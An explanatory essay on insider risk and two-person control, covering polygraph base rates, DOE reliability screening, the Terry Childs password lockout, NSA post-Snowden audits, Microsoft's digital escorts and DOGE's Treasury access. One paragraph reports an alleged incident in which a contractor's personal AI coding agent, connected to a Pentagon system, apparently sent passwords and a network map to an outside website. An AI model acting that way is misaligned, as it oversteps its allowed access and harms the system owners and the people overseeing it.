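The rule reproduced by FindLaw requires an Energy Department manager who learns of a safety or security concern about an employee to act on it. In practice, the manager takes the employee off sensitive duties while someone looks into the concern. The reason may be as ordinary as taking a strong painkiller after an operation, and the employee returns when the treatment ends. Such a suspension is much easier to accept than one under the loyalty orders because it involves no accusation.

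The armed forces can reinstate someone after a formal decertification if the reason no longer exists and the person meets the current standards. According to ClearanceJobs, the head of the military department or agency must approve the request. A reason such as drinking or depression can cease to exist, unlike the lie Oppenheimer told in 1943. These procedures cover only findings about an individual's fitness, so they did not protect the nuclear weapons agency staff whom the government dismissed in 2025 to cut jobs.

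A commander is well placed to make the decision because they see the person every week and can act within minutes. But a commander who is short of crews has a reason to overlook a problem, and one who dislikes a subordinate can use the decision to remove them. The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* simplifies the process so that certifying officials can decide more efficiently, which makes their judgement more important. Screening can also discourage honesty, because an officer who expects to lose duties after seeing a psychiatrist may decide not to see one.

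### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily responses during questioning, and an examiner uses them to infer whether the person is lying. After a spying scare at Los Alamos, the Energy Department planned to test thousands of its employees. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) assessed the science and worked through an example with 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies.

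The example assumes an accuracy index of 0.90, which means that if one spy and one innocent employee take the test, the spy will get the more suspicious score nine times in ten. The council thought real screening would be less accurate. Examiners must still choose how suspicious a score has to be before a person fails.

| Outcome | Threshold set to catch most spies | Threshold set to spare the innocent |
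|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Innocent people who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Chance that someone who fails is a spy | 0.5% | 4.9% |

With the first threshold, the test catches 80 per cent of the spies (8 of 10) and wrongly fails 16 per cent of everyone else (1,598 of 9,990). A person who fails therefore has about a one in 200 chance of being a spy (8 out of 1,606). Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. With the second threshold, only 39 innocent people fail, but 8 of the 10 spies pass.

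The trouble comes from the base rate, the share of spies among the people tested. Suppose instead that a document has leaked and that one of the ten people who had access to it is guilty. With the first threshold, a person who failed the same test would have about a 36 per cent chance of being the culprit. That would not justify dismissing anyone, but investigators could use it to decide where to look first.

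The base rate also helps to explain why screening for fitness works better than screening for treachery. If 500 of the 10,000 employees had a serious drinking problem (an invented number), a test with the same error rates would identify 400 of them and wrongly flag 1,520 other employees. About one in five of the people flagged would have the problem, and a doctor could examine them all. But most heavy drinkers never steal or sabotage anything, so finding and treating them prevents accidents but does much less to identify the rare employee who intends harm.

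Real polygraph screening probably performs worse than in the National Research Council's example. All 57 studies that the council used to estimate accuracy concerned specific incidents, usually mock crimes, where the person knows what the question refers to. A screening question such as "Did you ever reveal classified information?" is vaguer, and an honest scientist may worry about a conversation from years ago. Trained spies may also be able to control their responses. The council cites evidence that truthful people from stigmatised groups can react as liars do, so innocent people from these groups may face more false alarms. It called the evidence as a whole "scanty and scientifically weak".

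### Deterrence and confessions

Defenders of the polygraph reply that it does not have to detect lies to be useful. A person who believes it works may decide not to spy or not to apply for the job, or may confess to something during the examination. The National Research Council also thought polygraph testing probably had some value for deterrence and for drawing out admissions, though the council had to rely on field reports and indirect evidence.

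However, the council pointed out that these benefits depend on people believing in the test, whatever its accuracy. That belief can also lead managers to relax other precautions, and good scientists may leave because they fear a false accusation. Deterrence is weakest against foreign agents, the people who matter most, because their intelligence service can tell them how poor the test is. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two polygraph examinations while he was spying for Moscow.

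The council concluded that agencies should use a failed test, if at all, only as a reason to investigate further. Medical screening similarly follows a cheap first test with a more accurate one, but there is no test for lying that is more accurate than the polygraph. The Energy Department later narrowed its programme from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. This reduced the number of false accusations at any given threshold by about nine-tenths. However, an employee who fails the test is still about as likely to be innocent as before, unless spies are much more common among the people still in the programme than among the rest.

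### Insiders who had passed

*A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) reports that insiders were involved in every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. Bunn and Sagan think insiders probably carried out the other thefts too, because nobody noticed the material disappear. In 1992, Leonid Smirnov, an engineer at a Russian nuclear plant, stole about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in amounts too small to stand out in the plant's accounts. Another insider set off explosives on the steel lid of a reactor vessel. These cases show that a determined insider can get past the guards, but they don't show how often screened employees steal, because nobody has counted the employees who never did.

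The best-known failures in the American programmes mostly involved carelessness and misconduct. In 2007 Air Force crews mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber and flew them from North Dakota to Louisiana, and nobody noticed for about 36 hours. In 2014 the Air Force discovered that missile launch officers in Montana had been sharing the answers to a monthly test, and implicated about 90 of them. The pass mark was 90 per cent, but commanders had come to expect perfect scores. Screening people one at a time is poorly suited to finding a habit shared by a whole unit, especially if its commanders have encouraged it.

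Drug tests also miss any drug they do not cover. The Associated Press reported in 2018 that the Air Force had disciplined 14 airmen at a missile base in Wyoming over illegal drugs, after investigators found that some of the troops guarding the missiles had taken LSD. The military had dropped LSD from its standard drug tests in 2006.

In another case, the FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a researcher at an Army biological defence laboratory, had posted the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. He had a long history of psychiatric treatment and had described paranoid thoughts in emails to a former colleague, yet he kept his access to anthrax for years after the attacks. Better tests would not have helped much, because people around him already knew about these warning signs and did not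 act on them.

The nuclear weapons programme supplements screening with two-person control, which means nobody may work alone with a weapon. The rule protects against both impaired and disloyal colleagues, without anyone having to identify them in advance. It can still fail if someone coerces both members of the pair. The Northern Bank in Belfast needed two employees to open its vault, and in December 2004 robbers took the families of two of them hostage. The two men, who had done nothing to fail any screening, helped the robbers take about £26 million.

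## Watching system administrators: San Francisco, the NSA and Microsoft

Two-person control is easier to enforce around a warhead than on a computer network. Guards can see whether a technician has gone into a bunker alone, but a system administrator may work from home at night, typing commands that few colleagues could follow. Employers have often relied on administrators they trust, or who at least hold a clearance. In 2008 San Francisco lost control of its network to an engineer who was the only person with the passwords. In 2013 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government, discovered that a contractor with a clearance had taken a huge number of its files. For almost a decade until 2025, Microsoft used Americans with clearances to supervise engineers in China, though many of these supervisors could not understand the engineers' work.

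### One engineer with all the passwords

Terry Childs was the principal network engineer in San Francisco's technology department. In 2005 he began building FiberWAN, a network that would carry email, databases and internet traffic for most of the city's departments. He had lobbied to do the work himself instead of leaving it to Cisco, which made the equipment. According to the California Court of Appeal's *People v. Childs* (2013), at first he shared the administrative password with his assistant, Glacier Ybanez, and all the network engineers could see the configurations (the instructions that make the network run).

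In 2006 the department's chief operating officer, Richard Robinson, received complaints about outages and blamed some of them on unrecorded changes. When management reminded the engineers to record every change, Childs took it as an attack on his authority. He threatened to take stress leave if the department outsourced any of the installation. When Ybanez returned from another assignment in the spring of 2007, the passwords had changed and the backup configurations were gone from the shared server. Childs refused to give him access in case he passed it on to management. Ybanez said he would if they asked, because the codes did not belong to him.

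Their manager, Herbert Tong, found out in May 2007, when one department had trouble reaching a state database while Childs was away and Ybanez could not get in to fix it. Tong understood the danger but waited nine months before ordering Childs to share access. He was under pressure to finish the network, Childs was working hard on it, and Tong feared that a confrontation would make Childs work less. He hoped to finish within six to nine months and then move Childs to another project. Tong thought that if the passwords were still missing then, a new administrator could reset them with the equipment's recovery feature. He later agreed that Childs could disable that feature for one agency as a security measure, but Childs disabled it on every department's equipment.

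Before a long absence, Childs would give Tong a sealed envelope that he said contained the passwords. Tong returned it unopened to prove that he had not used them, so he never learned whether they worked.

Vetting had little effect on any of this. Childs had felony convictions in another state that he had not fully disclosed when the city hired him. A sheriff learned about them in 2005 and, after consulting a supervisor, let him work on the project anyway. In late 2007 the city prepared to connect its police systems, which required a criminal background check, and Childs balked. Tong and law enforcement officials let him continue with Ybanez, who had passed the check, as his escort. Ybanez could probably follow what Childs was doing, but he was junior to Childs and had no administrative access. Childs later gave himself a way to enter the network from home without leaving a record, so an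 escort beside him at work could not see everything he did.

A proper background check in 2003 might have kept Childs out of the job. But the danger came from his sole control of the network, which an engineer with a clean record could have acquired just as easily.

### Twelve days without an administrator

In February 2008 Tong finally told Childs to give Ybanez access. Childs refused, and also refused to give Tong the passwords, partly on the grounds that he had copyrighted the city's configurations. In May, when staff heard about possible layoffs, he told a colleague that he had "the keys to the kingdom", which he later described as a joke about his skill. On 20 June he angrily confronted a security manager who had come to make an inventory of the network's equipment, and managers began to worry about violence. Robinson learned only then that nobody else could administer the network, more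 than a year after Tong had found out.

On 9 July Robinson told Childs he was reassigning him and asked for the passwords, while Tong and Cisco staff listened on a speakerphone, ready to test the passwords. Childs claimed he no longer had access, then gave false passwords, and said management was not qualified to have the real ones. A police inspector warned him he might be breaking the law, but he still refused. The city put him on leave, and he left with a city laptop and the backup configurations in his backpack. Police arrested him on 12 July. On 21 July he gave the correct passwords to the mayor, Gavin Newsom, through his lawyer.

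The network, which served more than 65 departments, kept running for those twelve days, but nobody could repair, update or extend it. The city also postponed maintenance on the building's power supply because a loss of power might have erased the configurations. It paid consultants $646,000 and used staff time worth $220,000. An expert estimated that rebuilding the configurations would have cost only $300,000 but would have interrupted services for days. The city also had to find out whether Childs had left himself other ways into the network.

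A jury convicted Childs of denying computer services to an authorised user. The trial judge sentenced him to four years in prison and later ordered him to pay the city $1,485,791. On appeal, Childs argued that the law was meant for hackers and that his case was an employment dispute. The California Court of Appeal rejected this argument and upheld the conviction. Unlike several other offences in the same statute, this one does not require unauthorised access, and in 1999 legislators had narrowed the protection for employees out of concern that disaffected staff would tamper with company data. The judges did accept that not every misuse of an employer's computer is a crime.

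Parts of Childs's defence were reasonable. Three experts testified that giving out a password over a speakerphone was unwise, and one defence expert said that managers generally do not need administrative access. But these were reasons to give the password privately to another engineer, and Childs had repeatedly refused to give it to Ybanez. Within days of regaining control, the city gave several engineers access to the network and its backups. It could have done so in 2007 at almost no cost, though it might have lost Childs's goodwill.

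### The contractor who took the files

Edward Snowden had passed the kind of screening that Childs avoided. He held a top-secret clearance and worked for private contractors at an NSA site in Hawaii, partly as a system administrator. Between August 2012 and May 2013 he took about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents, according to the Defense Department Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016). Journalists who worked with him have rejected government estimates of that size. If the figure is right, he took about 5,000 documents a day on average. Monitoring software might detect that volume without anyone judging his character, although administrators also move large amounts of data for ordinary reasons, such as backups.

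Snowden gave documents to journalists and said the public should know what the NSA was collecting. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that one programme he had exposed, the bulk collection of Americans' phone records, went beyond what the law allowed. To judge his loyalty, an investigator would have had to ask what he was loyal to, but limits on copying would have worked the same way whether he was a whistleblower or a spy.

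The NSA responded with what became 40 "Secure-the-Net" initiatives. Its director, Keith Alexander, promised a two-person rule and a large cut in the number of system administrators. The agency later set a June 2015 deadline for completing all the initiatives. That month it told the congressional intelligence committees that it had finished 34 of them. Congress asked for an independent check, and in 2016 the Defense Department Inspector General audited seven initiatives at four sites. The auditors picked the seven because they carried the most risk, so the results do not show how the other 33 went.

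| What the NSA set out to do | What the auditors found |
|---|---|
| Divide administrators into tiers, with access according to their tasks | Done |
| Count the administrators and remove access from those who did not need it | Done |
| Require two people for access to data centres and machine rooms | Partly done |
| Require a second proof of identity from administrators | Partly done, with some high-risk users left out |
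| Monitor what privileged users do | Not done effectively |
| Reduce the number of privileged users | Not done |
| Reduce the number of people allowed to move data on removable media | Not done |

The NSA took privileged access away from some people, but auditors found that its total number of privileged users rose steadily afterwards. FCW's *Watchdog* (2017), however, credited the NSA with culling its administrators. When the agency set out to reduce the number of privileged users, it did not know how many it had. It had tracked them in a spreadsheet that officials could no longer produce. Between July and September 2013, it removed one group's privileges and made its members reapply by email with a reason, but it did not require this of all privileged users. It recorded the reduction as complete in July, while people were still applying.

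The people the NSA authorised to move data on removable media could have done much the same as Snowden. They could download and transfer top-secret data, according to a New York Times report quoted in Schneier's *NSA Insider Security Post-Snowden*. The NSA's list of these people had become corrupted before the breach, so the agency guessed how many there were. Early in 2014 it made everyone who wanted this permission apply for it. Fewer people applied than the agency had guessed, and it counted the difference as a reduction. The number of approved users then grew over the next year.

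Censors removed the totals from the public version of the audit, so outsiders cannot tell how large these increases were. A growing network may need more administrators, but without a reliable list of who had access, the NSA could not have known whether an account belonged to someone who no longer needed it.

The two-person rule had a similar weakness. In Texas, Utah and North Carolina, the auditors found unlocked server racks and too little supervision in rooms that the rule was supposed to protect. Someone the NSA had let in for one job could therefore reach equipment unrelated to that job.

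The NSA called its progress "a good news story" and said that no single measure could remove the threat. It said it had taken a reactive approach because the danger was urgent. The auditors agreed that the NSA could not eliminate all the risk, but they blamed many of the failures on the lack of a strategy or a way to measure completion, as Government Executive (2017) also reported. The NSA had good reason to rush in the summer of 2013, but much less reason by 2016.

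Two days before the inspector general issued the audit, the FBI arrested Harold Martin, another contractor with a top-secret clearance. He had been taking classified material home since the 1990s, including documents written after Snowden's disclosures, and later pleaded guilty.

### Cleared to supervise, but not qualified

Whereas cleared people at the NSA misused their own access, Microsoft relied on cleared people to pass on the work of others. The Defense Department required anyone handling its sensitive data to be a US citizen, US national or permanent resident, but many of Microsoft's engineers worked in India, China and the European Union. Defence officials suggested hiring Americans to maintain the government's cloud systems. Indy Crowley, then a senior programme manager at Microsoft, told ProPublica that this would have made the cloud too expensive for the government.

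Microsoft instead used "digital escorts", people in the United States with security clearances. When an engineer abroad offered to take on a repair, an escort joined the engineer on a video call and entered the engineer's commands into the government's system. The system's data was unclassified, but some of it directly supported military operations.

The investigative news organisation ProPublica revealed the arrangement in July 2025. It found that many escorts were former military personnel with little coding experience. "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell," one escort said. One contractor, Insight Global, had about 50 escorts, who handled hundreds of sessions a month with engineers in China. Its job advertisement offered pay from $18 an hour and required a security clearance, but listed technical skills only as preferred.

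NIST's rules for maintenance in restricted government offices already required anyone escorting uncleared or foreign maintenance staff to be cleared, authorised and "technically qualified". Microsoft's contractors screened escorts much more carefully for clearances than for the necessary skills. A clearance made it less likely that an escort was a spy, but it did not help the escort recognise a spy among the people being escorted.

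Microsoft said that its global workers had no direct access to customer data or systems, that escorts received specific training, and that its own staff in the United States reviewed requests through a process called Lockbox. Automated code reviews and activity logs provided further protection. Pradeep Nair, a former vice president who helped develop the system, said the remaining risk was minimal. Matthew Erickson, a former engineer who also worked on it, agreed that a malicious engineer could disrupt only a limited range of systems. But he admitted that an escort would not know if a script with a harmless name did something harmful. He thought the escort's presence provided a recording and a witness.

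A recording can help investigators find out what happened, but Microsoft had to rely on Lockbox and the automated checks to prevent harm. Microsoft declined to explain in detail how Lockbox worked. If those protections were good, the escorts added little beyond meeting the citizenship rule.

### What the Pentagon knew

Microsoft also said that it had disclosed the arrangement and that the government had approved it. ProPublica later obtained the 125-page security plan Microsoft had submitted in February 2025. The plan described screened operators escorting "non-screened personnel", but it did not mention foreign engineers or China. The Defense Department's IT agency accepted the plan. Microsoft chose and paid Kratos, the company that assessed its security for the government. Microsoft said it had demonstrated the escort process to Kratos but not directly to federal officials. Kratos denied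 that the payment influenced its findings.

The Pentagon should have asked who the unscreened people were. Tom Schiller, a former Insight Global contractor, also warned it in 2024 by complaining to a Defense Department hotline. The IT agency's inspector general interviewed him and three others, then closed the case and referred it to management. When ProPublica asked the agency about digital escorts the following year, a spokesman at first could not find anyone who had heard of them.

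Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for Defense Department cloud systems within days of ProPublica's first article. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, wrote that foreign engineers from any country should "NEVER" maintain or access the department's systems, ProPublica reported. A month later, his department said that some foreign engineers under escort might be acceptable, depending on their country, if they could only view the systems. ProPublica also found that Microsoft had a similar arrangement in its cloud for other federal agencies, and the company suggested that it would stop using engineers in China there too.

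In late August 2025 the Pentagon sent Microsoft a letter of concern and began investigating whether the company's engineers in China had compromised national security, according to ProPublica. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon terminates use of China-based engineers to support cloud systems* reported that the Pentagon also ordered an outside audit of the escort programme that would include code the engineers had submitted. In September the Pentagon banned contractors from using staff in China on Pentagon systems and required them to keep a digital record of maintenance by other foreign engineers, according to ProPublica.

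Congress wrote a similar ban into law in December, extending it to Russia, Iran and North Korea. ProPublica's *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work* reported that the law also required the defence secretary to brief congressional committees by 1 June 2026 and then annually for three years. For a 2026 ProPublica podcast, the Pentagon said it could not comment on whether its investigation had found anything. No public evidence shows that an engineer in China used the arrangement to attack or spy on the government.

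The ban keeps out engineers in China, who worried the Pentagon most because Chinese law gives officials broad powers to demand data. But escorts who cannot judge an engineer's commands still cannot do so when the engineer is in Dublin, and a criminal who has stolen that engineer's account could exploit this weakness.

### When a second person helps

The second person has to understand the action, but not every escort needs to be as skilled as the engineer. For routine repairs, qualified reviewers can test a set of commands in advance, and the system can refuse any others. A less skilled person can then run the approved commands safely. New faults require commands that nobody has tested, so another engineer of similar ability must check them, which is the expense Microsoft had wanted to avoid.

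AI agents make this problem harder because a cleared person can now give them privileged access, and they work faster than anyone can check. IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* summarises a WIRED investigation from October 2026 into a contractor who reportedly connected a personal AI coding agent to an unclassified Pentagon system for about two months. The agent appears to have sent passwords and a network map to an outside website. Accenture said that an independent investigation had found the allegations without merit. If the allegations are true, screening the contractor did not protect the system from the agent.

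The second person must also be free to refuse. Microsoft's escorts could end a session and report it, but an escort who didn't understand the commands would have had trouble explaining why. The Insight Global escort had warned Microsoft for several years that escorts lacked the necessary skills, and Microsoft had thanked the escort for the warnings. Employers can make refusal easier by having the checker report to a different manager. They can also accept that some repairs will take longer, because checkers who are blamed for every delay will soon approve almost anything.

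The system itself must block the action until both people approve, as some AI companies now require for access to model weights. A written rule would not have stopped Childs, who could work from home without leaving a record. Locking the NSA's server racks would have been a crude but useful way to extend its two-person rule from the door to the equipment.

Finally, an employer needs more than two people who can give approval. Suppose each authorised person is available 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others. If there are only two, both will be available 81 per cent of the time, and either could lock the employer out by refusing. If any two of four can approve, at least two will be available more than 99 per cent of the time, and three would have to refuse to cause a lockout. But four people can form six pairs, any of which might collude, so someone outside the group should keep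 the records of what they approve.

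## Political control of US government systems in 2025

The US government makes most of its payments under a two-person rule. One agency employee enters a batch of payments in the Treasury's computers, and a second, the certifying officer, checks and approves it. The rule makes it hard for a single clerk to steal, but it doesn't determine who may supervise the system, read its data or hold up a payment. Donald Trump's administration and its opponents went to court over those powers within weeks of his return to office in January 2025. That winter and spring the administration also dismissed staff at the agency that maintains nuclear weapons and removed the director of the NSA. A year later it issued a rule that would make about 50,000 career officials easier to dismiss.

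### How the Treasury pays the bills

The Treasury's Bureau of the Fiscal Service made nearly 1.3 billion payments in the 2025 fiscal year, according to the Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Fiscal Service's Sensitive Payment Systems' Controls are Generally Adequate* (2026). These payments totalled more than $6 trillion and made up over 88 per cent of all federal payments.

A court ruling of 21 February 2025, FindLaw's *Opinion and Order*, describes how the bureau processes payments. An agency's payment file arrives in a "landing zone". The bureau checks the file, compares it with a list of suspect payees and tells the agency about any problems. The agency's certifying officer then approves the payments, and the bureau makes them. The agency is therefore responsible for deciding whether a payment is proper, but anyone who controls the landing zone can hold a particular file before any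 money is paid.

### Two newcomers and a departure

On his first day back in office, Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a temporary organisation associated with the businessman Elon Musk, to modernise the government's technology. He ordered agency heads to give it "full and prompt access" to all unclassified systems. The Treasury's DOGE team began with two members, Thomas Krause and Marko Elez. Krause worked unpaid while still running a large software company. Elez was a software engineer who had worked for Musk's companies SpaceX and X.

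David Lebryk, the Treasury's most senior career official, oversaw the payments bureau. He announced his retirement on 31 January 2025, and newspapers reported that he had clashed with Musk's allies over access to the payment systems. The Jackpot's *“DOGE” Access to Treasury Payment Systems Raises Serious Risks* cites a New York Times report that Trump appointees and Musk's allies had asked career officials to use the systems to freeze payments. The evidence for this clash comes mainly from press reports, so its details are less certain than those of Krause's and Elez's actions, which Treasury officials described under oath.

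Krause started as a consultant, and federal rules bar consultants from managing anyone. On 13 February the Treasury changed his appointment and gave him the duties of Lebryk's old post, which put him in charge of the bureau. By then a court had barred the DOGE team from the payment systems, so Krause could not look at the bureau's payment data himself, though he could give orders to the people who had access to it.

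### What access they had

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026) found that Krause never had an account of his own. Bureau staff opened whatever system he asked about and let him look over their shoulders. He could not change anything himself, but this arrangement left no log in his name, and officials could not give GAO a full list of what he had seen.

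Elez had accounts. GAO does not name him, but its dates and job titles match those in the court ruling.

| System | Purpose | Elez's access to data | Copy of the source code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment Automation Manager | Checks and groups payments before they go out | Read only | Yes |
| Secure Payment System | Lets agencies certify payments | Read only, except for one day | Yes |
| Central Accounting Reporting System | Produces reports on payments | Read only, no personal details | No |
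| Automated Standard Application for Payments | Lets recipients draw money such as grants | None | Yes |

The bureau recognised that this access was unusually broad and took precautions. Elez had to use a monitored laptop and could edit the source code only in a separate copy that did not affect live payments. When he tried to connect a USB device, the laptop blocked it.

The exception in the table was a mistake made on 31 January, when an administrator gave Elez's account the power to change data in the Secure Payment System, including payment amounts. Someone had switched the access request between "read-only" and "read/write" several times, and the last entry before approval was "read/write". The bureau corrected the error the next day. Elez first logged in on 5 February, so he never had the chance to use the extra access. Early court papers had suggested that he still had it when he logged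 in, which made the mistake look more dangerous than the logs later showed it to be.

The other documented lapse was an email Elez sent on 30 January to two DOGE employees at another agency. The attached file named more than 350 people and showed what the US foreign aid agency had paid them. Elez had no approval to send the file, and although he protected it with a password, he included the password in the same email. The bureau's software did not stop the email because staff had set it up mainly to catch personal data sent outside the government. The bureau found the email only when it examined his laptop after he left.

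### A clearance in one day

Elez started on 21 January and received an interim secret clearance the next day. The Treasury had classed his post as one whose holder could do "inestimable damage" to national security. It checked his fingerprints and reviewed his security questionnaire but had not finished a background investigation. The payments bureau had no rule on how much screening had to be complete before someone could see all its data. Elez resigned on 6 February, after the Wall Street Journal linked him to an account that had posted racist messages, which fingerprints and a questionnaire were unlikely to turn up.

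He left without completing his security training. The bureau told GAO that he hadn't needed to, because employees had 60 days to complete it and he had stayed for only 16. He also hadn't signed the rules for using the systems. Security officials assumed he had because he had a laptop, and employees were supposed to sign before receiving one.

GAO found that the bureau had fully implemented only 5 of the 14 controls it examined. The inspector general called the controls "generally adequate" because staff had followed the access procedures for 19 of the 20 users examined. These findings are compatible because the inspector general looked at a range of users, while GAO looked closely at one, who appears to have been the one exception in the inspector general's sample. The safeguards mostly worked for people who joined in the normal way but lapsed for an outsider with broad access whom the bureau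 was under political pressure to admit quickly.

Career employees set the wrong permission and forgot the form, so a rule restricting system access to career staff would not have prevented errors like these. Career employees also designed the precautions that limited the harm.

### What the courts required

Nineteen states sued on 7 February 2025, worried about their bank details and federal funding. Early the next day, a judge barred everyone from the payment data except career staff who needed it for their work and had passed background checks and security training. Read literally, the order shut out even the Treasury secretary. Judge Jeannette Vargas, who took over the case, exempted Senate-confirmed officials on 11 February.

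On 21 February Vargas replaced the emergency order with a preliminary injunction, which keeps restrictions in place while a case continues. She found that the Treasury had probably acted unlawfully by rushing to give the DOGE team access without properly considering the risks. But she refused to stop the team from building tools to flag payments, because the states had shown only a threat to their data.

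Vargas began to restore access in April. She granted it to Elez's replacement, Ryan Wunderly, after the Treasury satisfied her about his training, vetting and hiring, measures to reduce the risk, and reporting, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of New York v. Trump*. MeriTalk reported that he also had to complete the hands-on training that the Treasury normally required for similar access. In May she extended access to other team members on similar conditions.

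The government appealed anyway. In its *Brief for Defendants-Appellants* (2025), the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York argued that hiring employees and giving them access to data was routine internal management, which courts could not review under the law the states had used, and that a risk of disclosure was not a real enough injury to sue over. Other courts were more receptive to the government. In a similar case about Social Security records, a divided appeals court lifted the restrictions on DOGE in April 2026 because the challengers had not shown they were likely to suffer irreparable harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOGE Limits on Social Security Data Access Vacated on Appeal* (2026).

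Vargas dismissed the states' case on 23 September 2026. *One of the Original DOGE Court Battles Just Ended* (2026), from the conservative site RedState, gives one reason as DOGE's expiry on 4 July, as Trump's original order provided, which left no team to keep out. Two former members still worked at the Treasury, one as its chief information officer and the other as chief financial officer of the tax service. The judge also rejected the claims about flagged payments because the states had not identified any payment due to them that the process had stopped. *NY Judge Dismisses States' DOGE Treasury Data Access Suit* (Varona, 2026) gives the same two reasons. The dismissal also ended the preliminary injunction, including its training and vetting conditions. No court gave a final ruling on whether the original access was lawful.

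### Which payments stopped

The states also feared that the administration would use the system to cut off money Congress had approved. The DOGE team helped build a process for finding foreign aid payments in the landing zone so that the State Department could review them. On 7 February 2025 the process flagged four files, and the Treasury paid them all the same day. On 10 February it flagged another, and the State Department asked the bureau not to pay it. That is the only file the February ruling describes as held back. The administration stopped far more foreign aid by other means, mainly by having the awarding agencies freeze or cancel it.

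The states also cited press reports that DOGE had fed data from federal agencies into an outside AI system. GAO's account of what Elez did includes no such transfer. But GAO has covered only the period up to 11 April 2025 and is preparing a second report on what the team did later. Neither Krause nor Elez had answered its questions.

### The nuclear agency's dismissals

On 13 February 2025, the Energy Department dismissed probationary employees across its offices, including the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear warheads. Probationary employees have fewer job protections. Most are new, but some are experienced staff who were recently promoted.

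The number of dismissals is disputed. CNN (2025) reported that officials had fired more than 300 of the agency's staff. CBS News' *Trump administration fires and then tries to rehire nuclear weapons workers* (2025) reported up to 350, citing three unnamed officials. The Energy Department said fewer than 50. The best evidence is a letter to Senator Edward Markey a week later, in which the National Nuclear Security Administration (2025) said it had issued 177 dismissal notices and withdrawn 150 of them. The agency had received a list of about 300 probationary employees in January, which may explain the higher press figures. The department may have counted only the people it did not take back.

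The reversal began on Friday morning, and by late that night the agency's acting head had withdrawn all but 28 of the dismissals. Reaching the employees took longer because the agency had already cut off their work email and did not have their personal contact details, according to the Washington Examiner's *Nuclear agency struggles to contact fired employees* (2025). Cutting off accounts at once is sensible when an employer suspects theft, but nobody had accused these employees of anything.

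The Energy Department said the dismissed employees held mostly administrative and clerical jobs. This roughly fits the 27 people who stayed dismissed, ten of whom were programme analysts. The 27 also included two engineers and a programme manager. The manager and one of the engineers worked at the Pantex plant in Texas, where the United States assembles and dismantles warheads. The letter does not list the jobs of the 150 who returned. CBS News reported that about 30 per cent of the cuts were at Pantex, and that its staff held some of the highest clearances.

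The agency told Markey that it had judged each post by its immediate effect on national security and public safety. If it did so before sending the notices, it is hard to see why it withdrew 85 per cent of them within about a day. CNN's sources said the officials responsible had not seemed to know that the agency oversees nuclear weapons. The claim is anonymous, but the quick reversal makes it plausible.

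The administration took more care with its offer of paid resignation, exempting 503 posts, including 374 agents who guard nuclear shipments and 122 nuclear engineers and managers in the naval reactor programme. However, 153 other employees had asked to take the offer by 20 February, about as many as the agency had just recalled. The agency could not refuse any individual, even one who was hard to replace. It could only seek an exemption for that person's whole job category.

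No public evidence links the dismissals to an accident or a leak of secrets. Jill Hruby, who ran the agency under President Joe Biden, told TribLive that training for such posts could take 18 months or longer and predicted that many of those dismissed would never return, but according to the agency's letter, all 150 did return. The dismissals may still harm recruitment in the longer term, because new employees saw how easily they could lose their jobs just as the agency was trying to expand from one warhead modernisation programme to seven.

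### The removal of the NSA's director

On 3 April 2025 Trump removed General Timothy Haugh, who led both the NSA and Cyber Command, the military's force for operations on computer networks. Haugh's civilian deputy at the NSA, Wendy Noble, also lost her post. The administration gave no detailed public explanation. Laura Loomer, a far-right activist who had met Trump the day before, wrote that the two had been disloyal to the president. She also objected that General Mark Milley, whom Trump regarded as an enemy, had chosen Haugh.

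Loomer had an interest in exaggerating her influence, so her claim does not prove why Haugh lost his job. If she was right, he lost it over loyalty to the president rather than to the country, and she offered no public evidence that he had disobeyed an order. Trump had the legal power to replace him whatever the reason. Haugh's deputy at Cyber Command, Lieutenant General William Hartman, became acting head of both organisations, which provided some continuity. Democrats in Congress warned that the removal would weaken the country's defences against hackers. Outsiders cannot check this because the NSA keeps most of its successes and failures secret.

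### Schedule Policy/Career

A president can replace a general or a political appointee in a day, but most career officials can be dismissed only for cause and can appeal. In February 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which manages the federal civil service, issued a rule creating Schedule Policy/Career, a new category for career posts that influence policy. Agencies have proposed about 50,000 posts for it, or 2 per cent of the federal workforce, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Eases Path to Firing Federal Workers in Landmark Rule*.

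People in these posts would lose the right to appeal against dismissal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' cases. They would also lose the procedures an agency must follow before removing someone for poor performance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career*. Agencies must still generally fill the posts by competition. Political discrimination and retaliation against whistleblowers remain forbidden. But OPM (2026) says that the employing agencies will enforce those bans, rather than an outside watchdog, the Office of Special Counsel, so an employee who thinks they were dismissed for their politics would have to complain to the agency that dismissed them.

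About 94 per cent of the public comments on the proposal opposed it, according to Federal News Network's *Trump administration advances plan to strip job protections from career federal employees* (2026). This is weak evidence of public opinion, because people with jobs at stake are the most likely to comment. OPM set the rule to take effect in early March 2026, but the rule moves nobody until the president issues an order naming the posts. On 4 March, a group of unions and an organisation for public employees updated their legal challenge to the rule, according to the Economic Policy Institute.

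The category is for people who shape policy, so it would probably exclude most administrators who run a payment system, but it could include the officials who decide who gets access to it.

### Who should give the orders

The administration argues that voters choose a president to run the executive branch, and that a career official who blocks the president's instructions answers to nobody they elected. OPM says the rule will let agencies remove people for "intentionally subverting Presidential directives", among other reasons, according to Holtzman Vogel's *New Federal Rule Removes Civil Service Protections for High-Ranking Career Employees* (2026).

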